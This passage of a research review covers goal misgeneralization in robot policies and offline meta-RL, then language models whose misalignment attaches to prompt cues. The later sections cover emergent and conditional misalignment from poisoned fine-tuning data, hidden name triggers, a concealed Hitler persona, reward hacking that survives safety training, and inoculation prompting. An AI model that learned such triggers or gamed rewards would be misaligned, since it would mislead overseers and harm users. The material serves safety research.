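*When Vision Overrides Language* attributes the differences to architecture, training strategy and the way each model produces actions. Because all three vary at once, the comparison can't show which matters most. OpenVLA-OFT has 7 billion parameters and predicts actions by regression. π0 has 3 billion and uses flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into an action. π0.5 is an improved π0 with additional pretraining on data from outside robotics.

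π0's low scores without instructions could mean that it depends on the words, or that a blank instruction disrupts its behaviour because it is unlike anything in its training. LIBERO-CF helps to separate these explanations. On CF-Spatial, π0 touched the instructed object in 70.9% of trials and π0.5 in 39.3%, which fits the idea that π0 relies more on language. On CF-Long, π0 scored lower, with 20.4% against 51.6% for π0.5, although it had also done far worse on the Long suite without instructions. On that suite, at least, π0's failure without instructions is weak evidence about whether it follows them.

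High scores without instructions are easier to interpret because they show that the scene alone is enough to trigger the task. OpenVLA-OFT, which had the highest average, was also the least faithful model on LIBERO-CF. To find out which cue a model follows, researchers still need tests in which the scene and the instruction conflict.

### Nonsense, missing objects and paraphrases

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, replaced the instruction "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx". The robot still fetched the salad dressing, along nearly the same path. This is an illustrated example rather than a measured rate. Nonsense is also a weak test because it names no other goal, so a robot that follows every real instruction might still fall back on the usual task.

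When the researchers replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the gripper closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. This is goal aliasing, because the bottle had always been in roughly the same spot during training, so "fetch the salad dressing" and "grasp whatever is there" required the same movements. When the researchers moved the bottle, the two goals required different movements, and the robot reached towards the old position. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 of the simulator's units, and that of π0.5 fell to zero at about 0.4.

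Standard LIBERO scores miss all this because the test tasks are the training tasks, with changes to the starting positions that are barely visible.

One result seems to contradict the idea that robots ignore language. In *Let's Talk About Language! Investigating Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues reworded the instructions of LIBERO-10, also called the Long suite. For example, "put both the cream cheese box and the butter in the basket" became "in the basket, place both the cream cheese and the butter". OpenVLA's average success rate fell from 66% to 32%, which could not have happened if the policy ignored the words.

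Most likely, the robot used the sentence as a label for a memorized movement. A familiar sentence would then help trigger the movement, but a new sentence with the same meaning might not. If so, the robot was relying on an incidental feature of the intended cue, its exact wording. The training data encourages this. Wanna and colleagues found that most objects in the manipulation datasets they examined appear with fewer than ten different verbs, and with fewer than five in LIBERO-10 and in RT-1, a widely used kitchen dataset. Negations and conditions occur in under 2% of instructions, so a robot rarely has to respond to a word like "not".

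### Agents that infer their task from a log

A robot at least receives a sentence that states the goal. In *offline meta-reinforcement learning*, the agent has to infer its task from a record of somebody else's attempts. Training uses fixed logs from many tasks, with no further practice. Each log is a list of transitions $(s, a, r, s')$, where $s$ is a state, $a$ the action taken there, $r$ the reward and $s'$ the next state. A separate policy, called the collector here, produced the log for each task, usually while learning that same task. The agent learns and works as follows:

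1. The training program draws some transitions from one task's log. These are the context.
2. A network called the *context encoder* turns the transitions into vectors and combines them into a single vector $z$, which should identify the task.
3. A policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ learns from the logs to act well given the state and $z$.
4. In a new task, some policy collects a fresh log, the encoder computes $z$ from it, and the agent acts on that $z$.

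The designer wants $z$ to reflect the rewards and next states, because these depend on the task. But the states and actions also differ between logs, because each collector behaved differently. Yuan and Lu (2022), in *Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, give the example of tasks that differ only in which point on a plane the agent must reach. Each collector heads for its own point, so the direction of travel identifies the task as well as the rewards do, and an encoder can identify the task in every training log while ignoring the rewards.

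*Improved Context-Based Offline Meta-RL with Attention and Contrastive Learning* (Li, Huang and Luo, 2021) describes this as a special form of the memorization that Yin and colleagues found in meta-learning systems that ignored the examples defining their tasks.

The usual training objectives do nothing to prevent it. FOCAL, an early and influential method, trains the encoder on pairs of contexts $i$ and $j$ with the loss

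$$
\begin{cases}
\lVert z^i - z^j \rVert^2 & \text{if both come from the same task},\\[4pt]
\dfrac{\beta}{\lVert z^i - z^j \rVert^n + \epsilon} & \text{if they come from different tasks}.
\end{cases}
$$

The first line pulls vectors from the same task together, and the second pushes vectors from different tasks apart. The constants $\beta$, $n$ and $\epsilon$ control the strength and shape of the push. An encoder that separates the logs by direction of travel can achieve as low a loss as one that separates them by reward.

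An agent that infers its task from logged data can confuse the task with the skill of the policy that collected the data. In *Disentangling Policy from Offline Task Representation Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained agents to balance a pendulum under normal and doubled gravity. The policy that collected the normal-gravity data typically earned a return of 100, and the one for doubled gravity earned 50. They then supplied a normal-gravity log from a policy that earned only 50. FOCAL's encoder, which infers the task from the log, placed this log much too close to doubled gravity, and the agent performed poorly.

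### Splitting the information in the log

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Information Theoretic Framework of Context-Based Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, make the problem precise by dividing each context $X$ into two parts. The behaviour part $X_b$ contains the states and actions, and the task part $X_t$ contains the rewards and next states. If $Z$ is the encoder's output, the chain rule for mutual information gives

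$$I(Z; X) = I(Z; X_t \mid X_b) + I(Z; X_b).$$

The last term, $I(Z; X_b)$, measures what $Z$ reveals about where the collector went and what it did. The term before it, $I(Z; X_t \mid X_b)$, measures what $Z$ reveals about rewards and next states once the states and actions are known. Li and colleagues show that FOCAL in effect maximizes the sum, so it favors information about the collector's behavior as much as information about rewards and next states. CORRO, the method of Yuan and Lu, maximizes only $I(Z; X_t \mid X_b)$. CSRO adds a penalty on $I(Z; X_b)$ to FOCAL's loss, which puts its objective between those of FOCAL and CORRO.

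Maximizing only the task term sounds like a complete solution, but the logs limit how large that term can be. For discrete data,

$$I(Z; X_t \mid X_b) \le H(X_t \mid X_b),$$

which has the same form as the bound on what a robot's actions can reveal about its instructions. Suppose rewards and next states follow without chance from the task, the state and the action, and no state-action pair appears in the logs of two tasks. Each pair then determines the task, and with it the reward and next state, so the right-hand side is zero. The task term is zero for every encoder, including one that reads rewards perfectly.

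CORRO tries to fill in the missing comparisons. For a given state and action, it generates the reward and next state that other tasks might have produced, and trains the encoder to tell them from the real ones. Yuan and Lu first generated these with a single model fitted to all the logs. In the point-reaching tasks, where the collectors set off in different directions and their logs hardly overlapped, the model could only reproduce the one reward recorded for each state and action. The agent scored −9.41, no better than random movement, which scores about −9. When they instead added random noise to the rewards, the agent scored −5.19, close to the best possible score of about −5.

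Li and colleagues treat $I(Z; M)$, the information that the encoder's output $Z$ carries about the task $M$, as the quantity that all these methods approximate. In the training logs, however, the direction of travel is enough to identify every task, so an encoder that uses only direction also reaches the maximum. Maximizing $I(Z; M)$ on such logs therefore can't favour the encoder that uses rewards.

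### Swapping the collector

Yuan and Lu tested the trained encoders by changing who collected the context. They had saved the collecting policies at many stages of their training on many tasks. For each test task, they drew one of these at random to produce the log, so its habits usually belonged to a different task. They also tried a collector that moved at random. In Half-Cheetah-Vel, a simulated runner has to match a target speed, and returns closer to zero are better:

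| Method | Collector trained on the same task | Collector drawn from any task | Random collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline PEARL | −31.2 | −242.7 | −35.4 |
| FOCAL | −38.0 | −204.1 | −41.6 |
| CORRO | −33.7 | −89.7 | −42.9 |
| Encoder given the true task in training | −31.6 | −32.1 | −37.6 |

Offline PEARL trains the encoder together with the policy and adds no separate loss for identifying the task. It did well with the usual collector but worst of all with a swapped one, so its ordinary test score did not predict how it would do after the swap.

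Logs from the random collector did little harm. An encoder that relied only on habits would have learned nothing about the task from random movement, so these encoders must have been able to use the rewards. They probably learned to do so because every collector began its own training by moving almost at random, which left stretches in all the training logs where only the rewards and next states could identify the task. The encoders went wrong when a log contained habits that pointed to a different task.

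The point-reaching tasks showed the opposite pattern. FOCAL scored −6.06 with the usual collector, −7.34 with a swapped one and −8.64 with a random one, and this last score is almost as bad as that of random movement. In these tasks, its encoder seems to have relied almost entirely on the collector's habits to infer the goal.

The swap had less effect when tasks differed in their physics instead of their rewards. FOCAL's score fell from 225.4 to 193.3 on a simulated walker with varying mass and friction, and did not fall on a simulated hopper. The collectors all pursue the same objective in such tasks, so their habits may be less of a clue to the task.

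Much of CORRO's advantage on Half-Cheetah-Vel came from encoding one transition at a time. FOCAL's encoder receives a whole trajectory, which makes the data collector's habits easier to detect. A version of CORRO that encoded single transitions but generated no artificial comparisons scored −97.6 with swapped collectors, close to the full method's −89.7. FOCAL, given a loss like CORRO's but still encoding whole trajectories, scored −208.2.

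### Removing information about the collector

Later methods are designed to keep the collector's habits out of $z$. In *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Nakhaeinezhadfard, Scannell and Pajarinen (2024) train a second network to imitate the collector's actions, given the state and $z$. They then train the encoder to make the imitated actions as varied as possible. If $z$ contains no information about the collector, the second network can't use it to predict that collector's habits.

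Scores are scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert. In one set of tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk in a given direction. When the directions lay outside the training range, the paper's method scored 54.9 with a logged context and 27.6 when the agent collected its own. Under the same change, FOCAL dropped from 47.8 to 4.0 and CSRO from 51.5 to 8.5. Within the training range, the paper's method had no advantage over CSRO when the agents collected their own contexts; it scored 53.6 and CSRO scored 54.6.

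The method should help most when the collectors behave very differently from one another. Across environments, its benefit tended to grow with the average difference between collectors. The correlation was 0.75 for tasks within the training range and 0.69 for tasks outside it, but with so few environments, neither is statistically significant at the 5% level ($p = 0.058$ and $0.086$).

If every task has its own collector, a vector that identifies the task also identifies the collector, so removing all information about the collector would also remove the information about the task. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues keep FOCAL's loss to counter this, so their encoder is a compromise between identifying the task and removing information about the collector.

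Jia and colleagues add synthetic logs instead. They fit a model of each task's physics, then train an extra policy inside these models to act in ways that confuse the encoder, which learns to identify the task anyway. Over 21 sets of tasks with contexts from unfamiliar collectors, their agents averaged 2,845, against 2,189 for the next best method and 1,822 for CORRO. The approach depends on the fitted models being accurate in situations the collectors never reached, so they penalize the extra policy for entering situations where the models are uncertain.

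The newest of these methods is MetaSTAR, from Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models*. It trains a transformer to predict what the agent will observe next, including the reward, from past observations and actions. The actions are given, so the network gains nothing by predicting the collector's choices, and $z$ has to help explain how the world responds. These are its returns and those of four earlier methods on the direction-walking tasks:

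| Method | Logged context | Context the agent collects itself | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 194 | 115 | 59% |
| UNICORN | 210 | 140 | 67% |
| CSRO | 141 | 109 | 77% |
| CORRO | 183 | 149 | 81% |
| MetaSTAR | 236 | 230 | 97% |

Li and colleagues built UNICORN on their analysis. The order of the methods roughly matches that analysis, with FOCAL losing the most. But each method was run with three seeds, and the standard deviations are around 30 to 40, so only MetaSTAR's lead is clear.

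MetaSTAR does less well on some tasks. On Cheetah-Vel, the same target-speed task, its score fell from −33 to −60, no better than FOCAL's −57. On a point-reaching task with rare rewards, it fell from 42 to 21, though FOCAL, CSRO and UNICORN all ended at 6 or below. Part of that drop may be unrelated to the collector's habits. An agent that never finds a reward while exploring logs little evidence about its task, so any encoder has little from which to infer the task.

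Qian and colleagues also prove that $z$ depends little on the collector once the task is fixed. This is a better target than complete independence because it doesn't conflict with identifying the task. However, the proof assumes that the encoder is well calibrated for every collecting policy, and training can only test this on the policies in the logs. For a new collector, the proof therefore assumes most of what a builder would want to know.

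### What the two settings have in common

Both failures begin during data collection, when each task is paired with one scene or one collector. Adding variety within each pair does not break the pairing. Jia and colleagues trained agents on logs from one, three or five collectors per task, but each collector had still learned only its own task. When tested with unfamiliar collectors, FOCAL's average score was about 2,103 with one collector per task, 2,032 with three and 1,992 with five. The extra collectors also changed the quality of the data, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it gives no sign that adding collectors alone helps. The encoder needs training data that shows the same behaviour in different tasks, just as the robot needs data with different instructions in the same scene.

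The settings differ in how often the cues conflict. For a robot, they conflict only when someone asks for something unusual in a familiar place. An agent that collects its own context faces the conflict in every new task, because it has to start by guessing what the task is. If it guesses wrong, it acts like the policy that collected data for the wrong task, and an encoder that infers the task from behavior can then infer that same wrong task from the resulting log.

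The cues in a log are also harder to separate than a robot's instruction and scene. A builder can change the instruction without changing the scene, but a reward can be interpreted only with the state and action that produced it. If the reward is minus the distance between the runner's speed and the target speed, a reward of −1 implies a target of 1 or 3 when the runner is moving at 2, but 0 or 2 when it is moving at 1. An encoder therefore could not use the rewards without also receiving the states and actions.

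Unlike a robot trained by imitation, the agent keeps receiving evidence about its task after it starts to act. That evidence helps only if the agent has learned to use it during training. The agent in Shah and colleagues' sphere experiment could observe its own negative rewards, but it kept following the wrong bot.

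## Language models whose behaviour attaches to features of the training prompts

Developers *fine-tune* a language model, meaning they train it further, on data that different teams and outside suppliers contribute, often in different formats (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). A set of coding tasks may share a template that no chat example uses, just as a robot's demonstrations in one kitchen share a wall colour. If that set also teaches a behaviour that the rest of the data doesn't, the model can attach the behaviour to the template. Murray and colleagues (2026) found such links between formatting and content in post-trained models.

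The studies below measure what models write in reply to test questions, and calling the result a goal is an interpretation. If a model gives harmful advice whenever a prompt mentions the sea, that behaviour is equally consistent with a harmful goal, in Shah and colleagues' sense, and with a habit of producing the kind of text that followed such prompts in training. Either way, one can ask which part of the prompt the behaviour depends on.

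### Poisonous fish recipes

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Mixing harmless examples into the training data seems to remove it, at least on standard test questions. Dubiński and colleagues checked whether it comes back when the questions resemble the harmful part of the training data.

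They generated 6,000 recipes, half of them for fish dishes. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and no other recipe did. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were for fish. To test the models, they wrote a sea-themed twin for each of eight open-ended questions. These are the results they highlight for GPT-4o trained with 20% fish recipes:

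| Sea-themed question | Misaligned answers | Generic twin |
|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck in the maritime industry | 4.3% | 0% |
| Which historical figures to invite to a seafood dinner party | 1.4% | 0% |
| What to do when bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% | 0% |

Generic questions drew no misaligned answers at any of the three mixtures. The three sea-themed questions were selected from a set of eight, so their average is not the average for the full set.

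The recipes show how to answer a request for a recipe, but not whether the harm should extend to other requests, or to which ones. Both "poison the fish recipes and otherwise behave normally" and "be harmful whenever the sea comes up" fit the data. The trained model's behaviour matched neither rule exactly. When prompts had a sea theme, the model sometimes gave harmful answers on topics far from cooking, but most of its answers remained harmless.

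### A code-like format

The second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary chat, which differs from the code in topic and layout. Dubiński and colleagues asked the eight standard questions with no system prompt, and again with one that told the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers in that format.

| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, no system prompt | GPT-4o, code-like format | GPT-4.1, no system prompt | GPT-4.1, code-like format |
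|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who ran only the standard questions would have passed all of these models. For GPT-4o under the code-like format, increasing the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% raised the rate by less than three points. On some questions, the rate fell as the share rose.

Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*. They suggest that fine-tuning both shifts how the model behaves everywhere and creates tendencies tied to particular features of the prompt. Benign data counteracts the general shift but does not necessarily remove those tendencies.

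### How harmless data can create a trigger

Benign data can also strengthen the link to a cue. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German. Another copy, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never responded in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned copy responded in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none of the others. The extra training steps can't explain this, because training equally long on the first 5,000 lists produced no German.

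They explain the effect with a regression in which a task feature and a trigger feature add up to a score for the trait. Each of Michael's lists has both features, so the data determines only their sum, and a penalty on large weights shifts most of the score to the task. With the sizes from the earlier two-feature case, 3 for the task and 1 for the trigger, the task contributes 0.9 of the score and the trigger 0.1. A test question such as "Tell me a short story" involves no number lists, so the score is only the 0.1 from Michael's name, and the model answers in English. Adding the other users' lists, which contain the task without the trait, reduces the task's contribution to zero. The trigger then contributes the whole score, so the name alone is enough to produce the trait.

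The data that separated the two features therefore created the hidden trigger. The effect also occurs when traits aren't passed through lists of numbers. Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on 600 examples in which Michael asked for a bird and got an obsolete name from an 1838 book, answered him in a nineteenth-century manner 8.1% of the time. When 20,000 examples with other users and names still in use were added, it did so 71.9% of the time. A developer who checks a suspect dataset by fine-tuning on it alone can therefore miss the problem. However, more poisoned data can sometimes produce the behaviour on its own. In one run, Gemma-3-4b-it, trained only on 100,000 of Michael's lists, answered in German 74.0% of the time.

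### Safety training after the harm

Developers often do their safety training last. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 benign chat examples. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the questions used the code-like format, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the format. The rate for the mixture was 22.3%, so the later benign training also removed most of the conditional behaviour, even though the chat examples didn't use the code format.

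In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a worse result in a more realistic case. Their models had learned in reinforcement learning to get high scores by cheating. Dubiński and colleagues report that these models then went through safety training based on human feedback, with chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in agentic tests, where the model carries out a task instead of just answering a question. MacDiarmid and colleagues called this context-dependent misalignment.

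The safety training showed the models how to behave in chats but not in agentic work, so it fit both "behave well" and "behave well in chats". The 70% is the highest figure among several evaluations, but even a much lower one would matter to anyone deploying the model as an agent, because the chat results gave no sign of it.

### The situation and the request

A prompt often has two parts, a description of the user's situation and a request. Mai and Kaczér (2026) argue in *ContextLift* that conditional misalignment arises because the two parts predict harmful answers equally well, and simplicity bias favours the situation because it is the simpler feature. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad security, legal or medical advice, with harmless examples making up 20% of each set. The resulting models gave misaligned answers to general questions 1.9% to 5.6% of the time. Adding one sentence that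 placed the user in the relevant field, without changing the question, raised the rates to 18.9%, 41.9% and 58.2%.

If the situation is the cue, harmless answers that follow a similar situation should weaken it. The researchers used half of the added examples for copies of the other half and varied what they attached to the copies. The table shows misaligned answers after a sentence that places the user in the field:

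| Harmless examples added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Ordinary examples | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half of them plain copies | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Copies with an everyday situation | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Copies with a situation from the fine-tuning set | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Everyday situations accounted for most of the effect, although they had nothing to do with security, law or medicine. The copies may have taught the model to answer the request whatever comes before it, a more general lesson than "legal trouble is no reason for bad advice". The models still gave bad advice in over 92% of cases when somebody asked for advice in the field itself, so the copies hadn't simply undone the fine-tuning. Mai and Kaczér tested one model, and their cues come from the same fields as the situations they added, so other kinds of cue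 might still work.

Models can also apply a trained behaviour too broadly. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own domain, but the models carried the behaviour over to domains where it was inappropriate. Misalignment rates on gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model. The models failed to learn that the behaviour belonged only in certain domains, a condition the designers took for granted. Checking training examples one at a time would not reveal either failure.

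### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* changes the training prompts but not the answers. The developer adds a sentence to the prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, fine-tunes the model, and removes the sentence afterwards. This is meant to teach the model to show the trait when asked instead of by default.

Two groups published the method in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capitals, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in every prompt. Without the instruction, the model answered in English, still often in capitals. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts prevented most of the emergent misalignment that three datasets otherwise caused. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, used the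 method when training models on code that cheats its tests, and the models learned to program without learning to cheat as much. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in their reinforcement learning. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude.

One explanation is that the prompt changes what the model infers about the assistant from its behaviour. Insecure code suggests malice if nobody asked the assistant to misbehave, but obedience if the prompt told it to be malicious, so training with that prompt should change the model's default character less. Wichers and colleagues describe a similar idea in terms of optimization, in which a model that already misbehaves when the prompt asks it to needs little further change to fit the training data.

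*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a formula for this. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x, C)$ be the probability, before training, that the model gives response $y$ to input $x$ in prompt context $C$. Let $C_0$ be a neutral context, $C_s$ the same context with the inoculation prompt, and $q(y \mid x)$ the distribution of responses that training aims at. Leaving out terms that don't depend on the response, training in the neutral context acts like a reward of

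$$r_0 = \beta \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x, C_0)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale. With the inoculation prompt in place, the reward becomes

$$r_s = r_0 - \beta \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x, C_s)}{\pi_0(y \mid x, C_0)}.$$

The subtracted term measures how much more likely the prompt alone makes the response. Suppose the target probability for some response is 0.2, and its starting probability is 0.001 in the neutral context and 0.1 with the inoculation prompt. With $\beta = 1$, the reward for that response is about 5.3 without the prompt and 0.7 with it. The formula gives the amount left to learn, but it does not determine whether the model will learn it as a default or attach it to the prompt.

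### What brings the trait back

The early results came mostly from tests without the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tested models with that prompt and with others. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt gave misaligned answers even under prompts as harmless as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

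The researchers found a starker case with a dataset that hides a Hitler persona behind a formatting instruction. Models trained on it without inoculation said their name was Hitler 31% of the time when the formatting instruction was present. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the persona almost vanished when there was no system prompt, but they gave the name nearly every time when the inoculation prompt was present. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at a substantial rate. Results varied as widely between seeds as they did in the maze experiments. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never gave the name and others gave it in up to 90% of answers. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked much better, and the persona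 returned only under prompts very close to it.

A cue that developers design to mark unsafe examples is no safer. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses a new token for this, learned at an intermediate stage of training. Misalignment on familiar kinds of test was 0.21 under the default prompt, 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine and 0.38 when it mentioned a sandbox. The models often still showed misaligned behaviour when the prompt was negated, so they had attached that behaviour more to the token than to the sentence's meaning.

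These experiments trained models on text that other models had written, whereas reinforcement learning is usually *on-policy*, meaning that the model learns from its own outputs. To approximate this, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the same prompt. Under that prompt, GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers. Similar and opposite prompts no longer had any effect. On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. The formula suggests that it should usually help because answers the model writes under the prompt are already likely there, which leaves less to learn. In further tests, conditional misalignment rose as the training data became less likely under the model.

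Including the reasoning that precedes an answer in the training data also reduced misaligned answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 18.4% of the time after training on answers from a model that had not reasoned first. Training on answers with full reasoning lowered this to 3.1%. But the rate was 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the empty tags, so much of the reduction may have had another cause.

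### Whether any fixed prompt would do

A rival explanation is that a model trained with the same inoculation prompt in every example may express what it learned only when that prompt is present, whether or not the prompt describes the trait. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, call this *conditionalization*. On this view, inoculation works partly because removing the prompt makes the test context different from the training context.

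Two of these researchers had earlier run a control in seven training setups, replacing the inoculation prompt with a sentence unrelated to either trait, such as a fact about Venus. In most of the setups that gave clear results, at least one irrelevant sentence suppressed a trait to some degree. In the setup where the traits were Spanish and capitals, irrelevant sentences suppressed neither, and both carried over to new questions slightly better than usual.

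They also reworded the inoculation prompt thousands of ways, so that the model could not tie the behaviour to one fixed sentence. In some setups this restored the wanted trait and kept the unwanted one low. More often both traits returned, and with insecure code the rewording removed the whole benefit of inoculation. Conditionalization predicts this pattern, but varied wording may also weaken the intended effect of the prompt, so the test doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations. Each result came from a single seed. The researchers concluded that conditionalization explains part of the effect, with the size of that part depending on the setup, and that inoculation has a further effect when it works well.

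Other controls suggest that the prompt's meaning matters. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely resembled a working inoculation prompt for insecure code but did not say that the code often has subtle errors. Neither the placebo nor an irrelevant string of symbols prevented emergent misalignment. In another experiment, they first taught a model that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an instruction to speak Spanish, though "You are Alice" worked less well for capitals. A prompt that acted only as a fixed label would work without this earlier training. Wichers and colleagues also found that prompts which elicited more of the unwanted behaviour from the original model were better at inoculating against it, although the correlation was noisy.

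Contrasting data gives more support to conditionalization. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating under an inoculation prompt. Its rate of misaligned answers under that prompt was 6.7%, about the same as before training. When they replaced four-fifths of the examples with harmless answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the ordinary prompt did not change. The inoculation prompt had the same meaning in both runs, but only the second dataset paired its absence with good behaviour.

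Both accounts are probably right about different results. The meaning of the prompts explains why some inoculate much better than others, and conditionalization explains why so many loosely related prompts bring the trait back.

### Inoculation without a prompt

Riché and colleagues tested the two accounts by moving the inoculation out of the text. An *adapter* is a small set of weights added to a model, and their method uses two of them:

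1. Train one adapter on examples of only the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on data that shows both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
3. Discard the first adapter and deploy the model with only the second.

The first adapter already produces the unwanted trait while the second trains, so there is less pressure on the second to learn it. The researchers compared this method with two controls over nine setups. A frozen adapter with random weights gave about the same result as ordinary fine-tuning, so attaching an adapter doesn't help by itself. An adapter for an unrelated trait somewhat reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait, which is consistent with conditionalization. The adapter for the unwanted trait suppressed that trait best. The trait an adapter was trained on therefore matters most, and the presence of a learned cue has a smaller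 effect.

Some of the unwanted behaviour may still have become conditional on the discarded adapter, but no prompt can restore the adapter. In three setups where inoculation prompts left unexpected triggers, the basic adapter method left none that the researchers could find. An automated auditor searching for harmful prompts found nothing that made these models worse than the original. The researchers acknowledge that this is weak evidence, because a failed search doesn't show that no trigger exists. The basic method also kept less of the wanted trait. Versions with learned gates, which vary the strength of the adapters, kept more of it but let some triggers return. The adapter method also has the advantage of working on traits that no prompt can elicit, such as an unfamiliar cipher.

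### Showing when each trait should appear

When every training example has the same inoculation prompt, the wanted trait, the unwanted trait and the prompt always occur together. The model could learn to show each trait by default or only when the prompt is present, so four combinations fit the data. The developer wants the one in which the model shows the wanted trait by default and the unwanted trait only with the prompt.

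*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with *stratified inoculation prompting*. The method needs a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. These made up 5% of the data in the main experiments. The method repeats them until they make up a quarter of training and gives them varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait, including some that explicitly reject the inoculation prompt. All other examples keep the inoculation prompt. The clean examples are disambiguating contexts because they show what to do when nobody has asked for the unwanted trait.

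The researchers scored the unwanted trait from 0 to 100 under six kinds of prompt that don't request it:

| Unwanted trait | Ordinary inoculation | Stratified inoculation | Clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| All capitals | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
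| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

The results in the last column required twenty times as many distinct clean examples. Repetition explains only part of the improvement over ordinary inoculation, because the models improved less when the researchers repeated the same clean examples just as often but left the inoculation prompt on them. The wanted trait usually survived better as well. The score for answering in French, for instance, rose from 52.9 to 71.2, although the score for using technical terms in financial advice fell from 87.9 to 80.1.

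Emergent misalignment fell in all three harmful-advice setups, from 28.5% to 12.6% for finance, 11.0% to 2.1% for sports and 29.3% to 10.6% for medicine. The finance figures warrant some caution because they count only coherent answers. Between 415 and 466 of each stratified model's 1,200 answers were coherent, compared with 566 to 647 for ordinary inoculation.

Clean examples under other prompts also strengthened the trigger in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, and stratified inoculation has the same problem. In the French setup, the score for capitals was still 90.6 under the exact inoculation prompt but only 14.0 under other requests for capitals, so the behaviour had attached to one wording. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, the unwanted trait fell roughly in proportion.

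The method depends on recognizing clean examples. The researchers knew which examples were clean because they had constructed them, but a developer would have to rely on a classifier. When examples with the unwanted trait were left in the clean set, scores for that trait rose substantially, because those examples paired the trait with prompts that contained no instruction to show it. Inoculating clean examples by mistake did little harm, so inoculating is the safer choice when a developer is unsure about an example.

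## Varying the training contexts to rule out unintended bindings

A builder who still controls data collection can prevent many wrong bindings by recording contexts in which the incidental features don't predict the goal. The builder has to decide which features to vary, whether to vary them independently of the goal, how many values each should take, and how often these contexts must appear.

### Which features to vary

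The main features to vary are those that will change in deployment. If the robot will only work under one kind of lamp, its trainers don't need to vary the lamp. A feature that never changes in training can't indicate which goal is right in a given training context, but nobody will know how the robot will react if that feature changes later.

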